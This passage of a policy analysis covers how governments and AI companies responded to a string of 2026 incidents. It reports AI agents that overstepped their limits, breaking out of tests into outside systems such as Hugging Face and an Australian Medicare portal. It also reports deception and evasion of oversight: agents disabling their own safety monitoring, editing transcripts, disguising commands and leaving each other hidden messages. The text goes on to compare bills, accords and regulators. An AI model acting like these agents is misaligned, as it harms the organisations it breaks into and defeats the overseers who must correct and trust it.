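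The August reforms did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes further controls. The most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a model is safe enough. A model must be reviewed before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

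A model reached the internet less than a month after OpenAI announced stronger isolation, which is a bad sign. But OpenAI then stopped some of its most valuable work for eleven days, which is more than it had done in early July. No outsider could have ordered either pause, and OpenAI decided when each one ended.

OpenAI has also published more of its failures. In mid-September it introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and published six more cases (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases. On 20 October it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

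Other developers can learn from these reports, but OpenAI decides what counts as a case and can stop publishing. The practice may also hurt the companies that follow it, because a developer with 19 published cases looks more dangerous than one with none, even if the one with none has never searched its records.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Early reports list Musk's company as xAI and later ones as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

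The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. It originally included no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
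| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The first layer includes a promise to ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had disclosed such incidents over the summer, which very probably influenced the text. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI's admission, faster than most of the earlier responses to disasters, but it did not set up an institution.

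The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering this. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding" after the December meeting.

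The dates are also less demanding than they look, because a company must hire an auditor by the end of the year but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The hiring deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due. That could be useful if the auditor advises on the standards, but it would then be checking compliance with rules it had helped to write. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the deadline will reveal more about the other four companies.

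### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

Its first action, in October, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said the reason was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications while the company was testing it (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes, but no law set a deadline or a fine.

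The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, including one part on "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

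Clayton was to run the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, but by November the director's post was vacant. This is a familiar weakness of bodies that depend on a president's decision. Lewis's figures on federal agencies suggest that the next president could easily end the task force, and the current one could lose interest in it before then.

### The case for voluntary oversight, and the case against

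| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who controls publication | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry | Three researchers | The researchers, after OpenAI's redactions | METR's donors, plus free model use from OpenAI | It ended with the report in August |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR, after narrow redactions | METR's donors | Anthropic or METR |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four organisations | The assessors, after redactions and possible delays | METR's donors, in METR's case | OpenAI or the assessor |
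| OpenAI's published cases | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Audits under the accord | An auditor the company hires | Reports go to the company's board committee | The company | The company |

Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary evaluation to demonstrate. METR's staff were at OpenAI within eight days of its admission, while the US government was still waiting for the first company reports under its 2022 law on cyber incidents. Voluntary evaluators also saw material that a government inspector might have spent months fighting to obtain, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

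An official with a legal right to those transcripts would still have needed to understand them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The US government's testing centre had no permanent director in November, so a mandatory inspection that autumn might have been slower and less competent than METR's.

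Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is not truly independent, has too few staff, and has only powers over Anthropic that Anthropic could take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

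METR is better protected from financial pressure. It says it is funded by donations and discloses any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators also should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But METR needs access to models and staff, which only the companies it assesses can provide. Wijk and colleagues' footnote suggests that this need can influence a report even when no money changes hands.

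Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisors. The embarrassment of doing so is a real deterrent while journalists and politicians are paying attention, but it will probably weaken as they lose interest. Gyges also suspects that the arrangement could be a way to avoid real oversight. Nobody can check Anthropic's motives, but lawmakers might well decide that they no longer need to act because evaluators are already inside the company.

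The accord's auditors are a bigger concern than METR, because each company will choose and presumably pay its own. After Enron, Congress dealt with a similar problem by creating the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of public companies. Firms that audit AI companies have no such regulator. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have met their commitment under the accord.

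### How it compares with INPO

The nuclear industry's private inspectorate, INPO, is the best evidence that companies can police each other without a law requiring it. It judged every American plant against one set of standards. Under the accord, each of the six companies will have its own minimum standards, so results may not be comparable between companies, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such an organisation would be much closer to INPO than anything in the accord.

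AI developers would find it very hard to copy INPO's use of inspectors from other companies. Anthropic hid most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping competitors, and it would be very unlikely to show that evidence to an engineer from OpenAI. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they lack the influence of a fellow executive who runs the same kind of business and thinks another company is badly managed.

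INPO can put pressure on a company through other chief executives, its insurance premium and its board. The accord uses only the board, with each board committee reviewing only its own company, and gives companies no financial reason to do well. The Super Intelligence Force also has no powers comparable to those of the NRC, the regulator behind INPO.

Joseph Rees thought INPO worked because an accident at any nuclear plant could ruin every company. There is some sign of this shared risk among AI companies. Anthropic searched its own records when OpenAI confessed, and six competitors signed the same document. But Australian anger was mostly directed at OpenAI, and a developer that pauses its training may lose customers to those that continue.

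The AI arrangements are better in one respect, because METR publishes its assessments and can say when a company has removed something important, while INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. INPO had less authority in its first years than it did later, so a weak start does not rule out stronger oversight of AI. The companies would still need a reason to accept stronger inspection once the incidents of 2026 no longer draw attention.

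### Passing a warning to the next company

For the task force, Emil Michael is working on a reporting system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The plan could grow into a shared incident response team, but warnings that companies give the government might not reach other developers.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If anyone used the forum to pass on what OpenAI's staff had seen in May, this did not prompt Anthropic to search its records before OpenAI's public statement in July.

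Existing computer response teams can deal with part of the problem. When agents exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's package manager, the program that supplies them with software, OpenAI told the manufacturer, as it would have after an attack by a person. Other AI developers needed a different kind of warning, that agents supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages in the package manager since 12 May. Developers with similar systems could have checked for such messages only if someone had told them what to look for. OpenAI's staff noticed the activity about six weeks before the break-in.

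Several organisations have proposed something that could do this job, including Chatham House (rapid-response teams) and the Foundation for American Innovation (a response network for agent incidents). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to apply the lessons of agent incidents to monitoring, security and incident response. It also asks them to require developers, and companies that host or use AI models, to secure the systems they control. A shared team would be only a small part of this broader programme of regulation.

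Whoever runs such a team will have to persuade companies to call it. Pilots reported their mistakes to NASA because it could not punish them. The Super Intelligence Force began by threatening companies that report late, so companies may promptly report incidents that would have come out anyway and stay silent about the rest. A body that offered some protection for early reports would probably receive more of them.

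The team could not simply copy NASA's confidentiality, however. When an agent breaks into a system, the victim may need to change passwords that day, whereas a near miss in the air usually leaves nobody to notify. The team could withhold the developer's name from the public for a while, but it would have to tell the victim immediately.

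## July to December 2026: bills, regulators and international channels

Members of the US Congress wrote the main bills on AI incidents before 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. None of the bills had become law by December. The Trump administration relied instead on the voluntary White House accord and on older powers meant for other purposes. Australia, which had suffered a smaller breach, planned a new regulator.

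### The bills were ready

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill covering much of AI policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which three U.S. House members introduced on 18 June, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. A Senate bill on tracking AI incidents followed on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

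In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was full. Three House bills went into the most detail about incidents.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 25 June | 23 July | 23 July |
| Earliest dated text | 23 June | 13 July | 4 June, as part of the larger draft |
| Who must report | Developers the Commerce Department designates | Companies earning $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
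| Time to report | 7 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who could stop a model | Nobody | Homeland Security | Commerce Department |
| Largest civil fine | $2 million a day | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million a day for defying an order |

### Reports that nobody could use in court

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House without co-sponsors. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which developers and models are risky enough to cover. Even if Congress had passed it on the day he introduced it, the department could have waited until 22 December to name them.

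Once covered, a developer would have seven days to report an event after it knew, or reasonably believed, that the event had happened. The main kinds are:

- a model trying to escape human control, deceive its testers or get into systems without permission;
- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or an attempt by the model to copy them out;
- abilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction;
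- evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without prompting, if this could affect national security or public safety;
- a near miss that would have been serious if a third party or luck had not prevented it.

The near-miss clause could fit the Hugging Face case, because the victim contained the intruders after OpenAI's safeguards had failed. But the bill also exempts some tests. A developer would not have to report attempts to escape control if they occurred only in an evaluation designed to produce them, the model was not in public use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would behave in public use. OpenAI could have pointed out that it was running a hacking test, and that the same tendency was far weaker under ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. It would have been harder to argue that the test was designed to produce an attack on another company. The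 exemption would not have covered the Medicare portal case, because that agent was supposed to be researching medical spending.

If the duty had already applied, OpenAI might have had to file a report by 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. That deadline would have fallen seven days after its staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. In the Medicare case, the deadline would have been 19 August at the latest, 22 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

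But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department in Washington. None of the three bills requires anyone to notify an organisation when an agent has broken into it. This is a serious omission, because the victims of most of the 2026 break-ins had not noticed them.

Moran's bill addresses companies' fear of incriminating themselves. Courts could not accept a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that developer. Officials could still act on it to prevent harm, and prosecutors could use evidence they had found elsewhere. Pilots get similar protection for reporting to NASA, but theirs does not cover crimes or accidents. Under the bill, if a developer reported a destructive break-in, a regulator could not base a new rule for that company on the report.

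LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and no amendments.

### A kill switch with an exception for tests

Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's headline mentioned both the bill and the break-in: *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The break-in surely helped the bill get attention, but it cannot have shaped most of the contents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly reported an intruder and a week before OpenAI knew that the intruder was its own.

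The companies it covers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things, in proportion to the danger. It would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. A federal appeals court could review the order.

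*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's definition of an incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. It also includes a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend.

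All of these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack started in a structured test, so OpenAI would have had a good argument that the best-known AI agent incident was not an incident under the act. A government lawyer could answer that the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Even the Medicare case is uncertain, because OpenAI found it among its records of training and test runs.

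Developers should look for dangerous behaviour, and a law that treated every bad test result as an emergency would discourage them from looking. The exception is meant to prevent this, but it could do so without excusing tests that affect outsiders.

Another problem is that the department would give the order through the director of CISA, a post that was still vacant. An acting official could presumably sign it, but would have to decide very quickly whether shutting down a model used by hospitals or power companies was more dangerous than leaving it on. The bill does tell officials to consider that risk.

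### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to creating a regulator. Obernolte and Trahan took it from their June draft and introduced it with two more members from each party. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the post might avoid the Senate fights that have left CISA without a director, but it would be less independent.

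The duties would increase with a company's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit. The developer and auditor could not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the audit's result.

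The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would need continuing assessment by a government-licensed "independent verification organization". These verifiers would see unredacted material, including on models that only the company's staff use. They would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Under the White House accord, by contrast, unlicensed auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or failed to identify that models it had approved were inadequately protected.

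This is similar to what Congress did for company accounts after Enron, though with a government official in place of the PCAOB. It would be slow to start, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and companies would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. It is also unclear whether enough qualified verifiers exist.

In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department restrict or suspend a model, including one in internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a fresh finding of danger. The department would have to justify the order at a hearing. Lieu and Moran's bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order, so a company would depend more on the department's judgement.

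The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The act does not define the phrase, but OpenAI's July incident would be hard to exclude. If the discovery on 5 July was enough for a reasonable belief that such an incident had occurred, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face. To prevent that, an official would still have had to understand the report and call the company, and OpenAI's own staff, who had better information, had let the tests resume on 7 July. The deadline might have helped mainly by forcing someone at OpenAI to write down what had happened and send it to a senior person for approval.

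#### The price for the states

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its sponsors cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

The case for this is that a company with one model should not have to follow fifty definitions of an incident, and the federal definition is wider than California's. The case against it is that a future administration could leave the Under Secretary's office empty or decline to investigate, and the states could not pass stricter laws to compensate. This worry is realistic given what has happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025.

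LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Like the other bills, it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### September in the Senate

The Senate became interested in AI safety several weeks after the break-ins, partly because of a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that some lawmakers had been "jolted awake" by the researcher, who warned on resigning that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

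*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state laws. Meanwhile, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a different bill (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender, 2026).

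Congress would soon leave for the elections of 3 November, and on 16 September *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before then as "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, still tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill...* (2026).

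Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used the same procedure on 29 September for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and the objection does not show how many senators opposed it. Cruz also helped negotiate the Klobuchar bill, so he did not oppose all legislation on the subject.

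On the same day, President Trump and six companies signed the accord, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce their bill before the election. The accord may have made a law seem less urgent, but the talks were already in trouble. In October two leading Democrats announced new plans, one to make it easier to sue AI developers and one on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

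Senators had a recognised problem and several proposals that autumn, but the politics stream was missing. They had little time, and they could not agree on one bill or on how much power to take from the states. Birkland advises opponents of reform to delay until the alarm passes. In this case, supporters of reform caused most of the delay because they preferred different bills.

### Why the state laws did not clearly apply

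Of the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only California's SB 53 was in force during the summer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft in Congress closely followed a framework the three states had developed. The similarity is not complete, as Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

| Law | Start | Time to report | Largest fine |
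|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

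The deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident. California's law has four categories of incident. Two, theft of model weights and loss of control, require a death or bodily injury, and nobody was injured in any of the break-ins. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Finally, a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get round its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the Hugging Face case meets these conditions could be argued either way. Some agents had tried to edit their transcripts or disguise their commands. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the known examples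 of disguised commands were small, and OpenAI could say that they did not make a disaster with 50 victims any more likely, although its own description of the break-in as a warning shot "for the world" would weaken that argument.

Even this argument is weak in the Medicare case, because OpenAI has not reported that the agent deceived anyone at the company. The agent entered a foreign government's website and took non-public data, but California's law does not clearly require a developer to report that.

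The summer's experience weakens the case for narrow definitions. Legislators wrote them because companies had warned about paperwork and because a state office with a small staff could miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. But OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, few enough for even a small office to read.

California also keeps the reports confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one as a precaution without the public knowing. From 2027, the state is due to publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

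The state fines are small for these companies. The European maximum is more likely to affect their decisions.

### Europe's AI Office and the limits of its reach

The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a company's private code does not obviously fit any of these categories.

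A voluntary code of practice adds some detail for general-purpose models. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. If the break-in counted as a serious incident, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August.

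The AI Office has since sent requests for information, and the extent of its authority is disputed. The law applies to models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before release. One of the two models in OpenAI's test was unreleased, and the Medicare break-in happened in Australia. However, a developer's duty to assess and reduce serious risks begins before release. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run.

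If the exemption applies, Europe's strictest AI law will not cover the stage at which most of the 2026 break-ins occurred. Otherwise, the AI Office will supervise experiments on American computers with models that no European can use, and the US government would probably object. A request for information is a modest first step because the company can answer it without conceding the legal point.

### Australia plans a regulator

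In December 2025, Australia's government published a National AI Plan that set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards. The plan relied mostly on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. A year later, the government was planning an AI safety regulator. A rapid review after the Medicare breach had produced 18 recommendations.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Still, of the governments that had to deal with one of the 2026 break-ins, only Australia's planned a new regulator.

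One reason is that the Australian government was the victim, so ministers had to explain the breach to voters. By blaming the law as well as OpenAI, they identified something they could change.

Australia also has little to lose from stricter rules. It has no frontier developer, so a regulator would mostly impose costs on foreign companies, whereas the Trump administration was dealing with companies it regards as national assets in a race with China. Passing a bill is also easier in Australia. Albanese's party controls the lower house, and although it needs other parties' votes in the Senate, a single senator cannot stop a bill by objecting to it.

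OpenAI's late and badly addressed warning probably mattered as much as any of this, much as Cruise's incomplete account of its accident had in California. If OpenAI had phoned a minister in August, a review might still have followed, but the demand for a regulator would have been weaker.

The regulator was still a plan in December, so Australia's lead was only in what it had promised. The durability of earlier bodies suggests that the regulator is more likely to last if parliament gives it its own statute, its budget is secure, and people use it in years without a scandal. It will also need a way to obtain records from companies that keep most of their staff and computers abroad. A duty to tell victims promptly would deal directly with the delay in the Medicare case. A licensing system for every business that uses AI would cover many organisations that had nothing to do with that case, and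 critics could more easily call it an overreaction.

### What the United States and China have written down

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick message from Washington that a test had gone wrong could prevent a dangerous mistake, if the company had noticed the break-in and reported it to the government.

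Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its published account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

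The general principle is in writing, at least on the Chinese side, but the most specific commitment is known only from one official's description of a conversation. The incident channel has been announced but not set out in a treaty. By comparison, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents specifies which accidents a government must report and to whom. Unlike Chernobyl, the 2026 break-ins have not involved one country's silence making the harm to another worse.

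### Two candidates for overreaction

#### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The department was probably concerned about what the models could do. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model in April because of its hacking ability, and had launched a model of the same class for general use three days before the order. Roll Call (2026) mentioned the episode together with OpenAI's breakout when it described the pressure on Congress in July, but the break-ins cannot have caused the order, because Hugging Face had not yet been attacked and Anthropic did not discover its own models' intrusions until late July.

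Ten days before the order, the president had signed a separate executive order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine top models before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's later actions amounted to licensing. At the government's request, OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

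Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration in August about its "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026). Warner's office, in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the administration's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "haphazard" and its standards for judging a model's risk "opaque". The administration had just announced that it had finished its framework for the voluntary reviews, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and suggested changes. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

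The defence of the restriction is that a model good at breaking into computers can do damage within hours of its release, and no law gave the government a better tool. The restriction lasted 19 days and, like the trading pauses after the flash crash, was quick and reversible.

But a trading pause starts when prices move by a published percentage, so everyone can see why it happened and when it will end. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but this order affected Anthropic's customers generally. Developers could not know what would trigger another order or how to avoid one. A government could also use such a power to punish a company it disliked, and without published standards outsiders would find it hard to tell.

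To call the order an overreaction, one would need to know what danger officials saw in the models and whether the 19 days reduced it. The secrecy is easier to criticise. The FRONTIER Act would address much of this by requiring written findings, time limits and a hearing. It would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited another national security reason might still argue that they could use export controls.

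#### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The break-ins gave the bill's supporters new examples, but the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had already called for a prohibition in October 2025. The bill also arrived in the same month as the Anthropic researcher's warning, so there is no good way to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of people's other worries.

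Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the list of precursor traits could cover existing systems. Critics regretted similar breadth in several earlier laws. A pause in the United States alone might also move the work to other countries, as Uber moved its cars to Arizona, and companies and patients would lose the benefits of the delayed systems. The bill is also a poor remedy for the break-ins, because OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent, and better isolation and a prompt halt on 5 July would probably have protected Hugging Face.

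The ban's supporters are mostly trying to prevent a more capable system from killing everyone, which some of the people building these systems believe could happen. If those developers are right, a rule that waits for proof would come too late, and a pause would do little harm by comparison. Supporters can treat the break-ins as evidence that developers do not control even today's agents. Whether the ban is an overreaction depends mainly on how likely that disaster is, and a few weeks of intrusions by weaker systems cannot establish that.

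The bill had not become law by December, so its benefits and drawbacks were still hypothetical. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders kept asking for the full version, and in early December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech.
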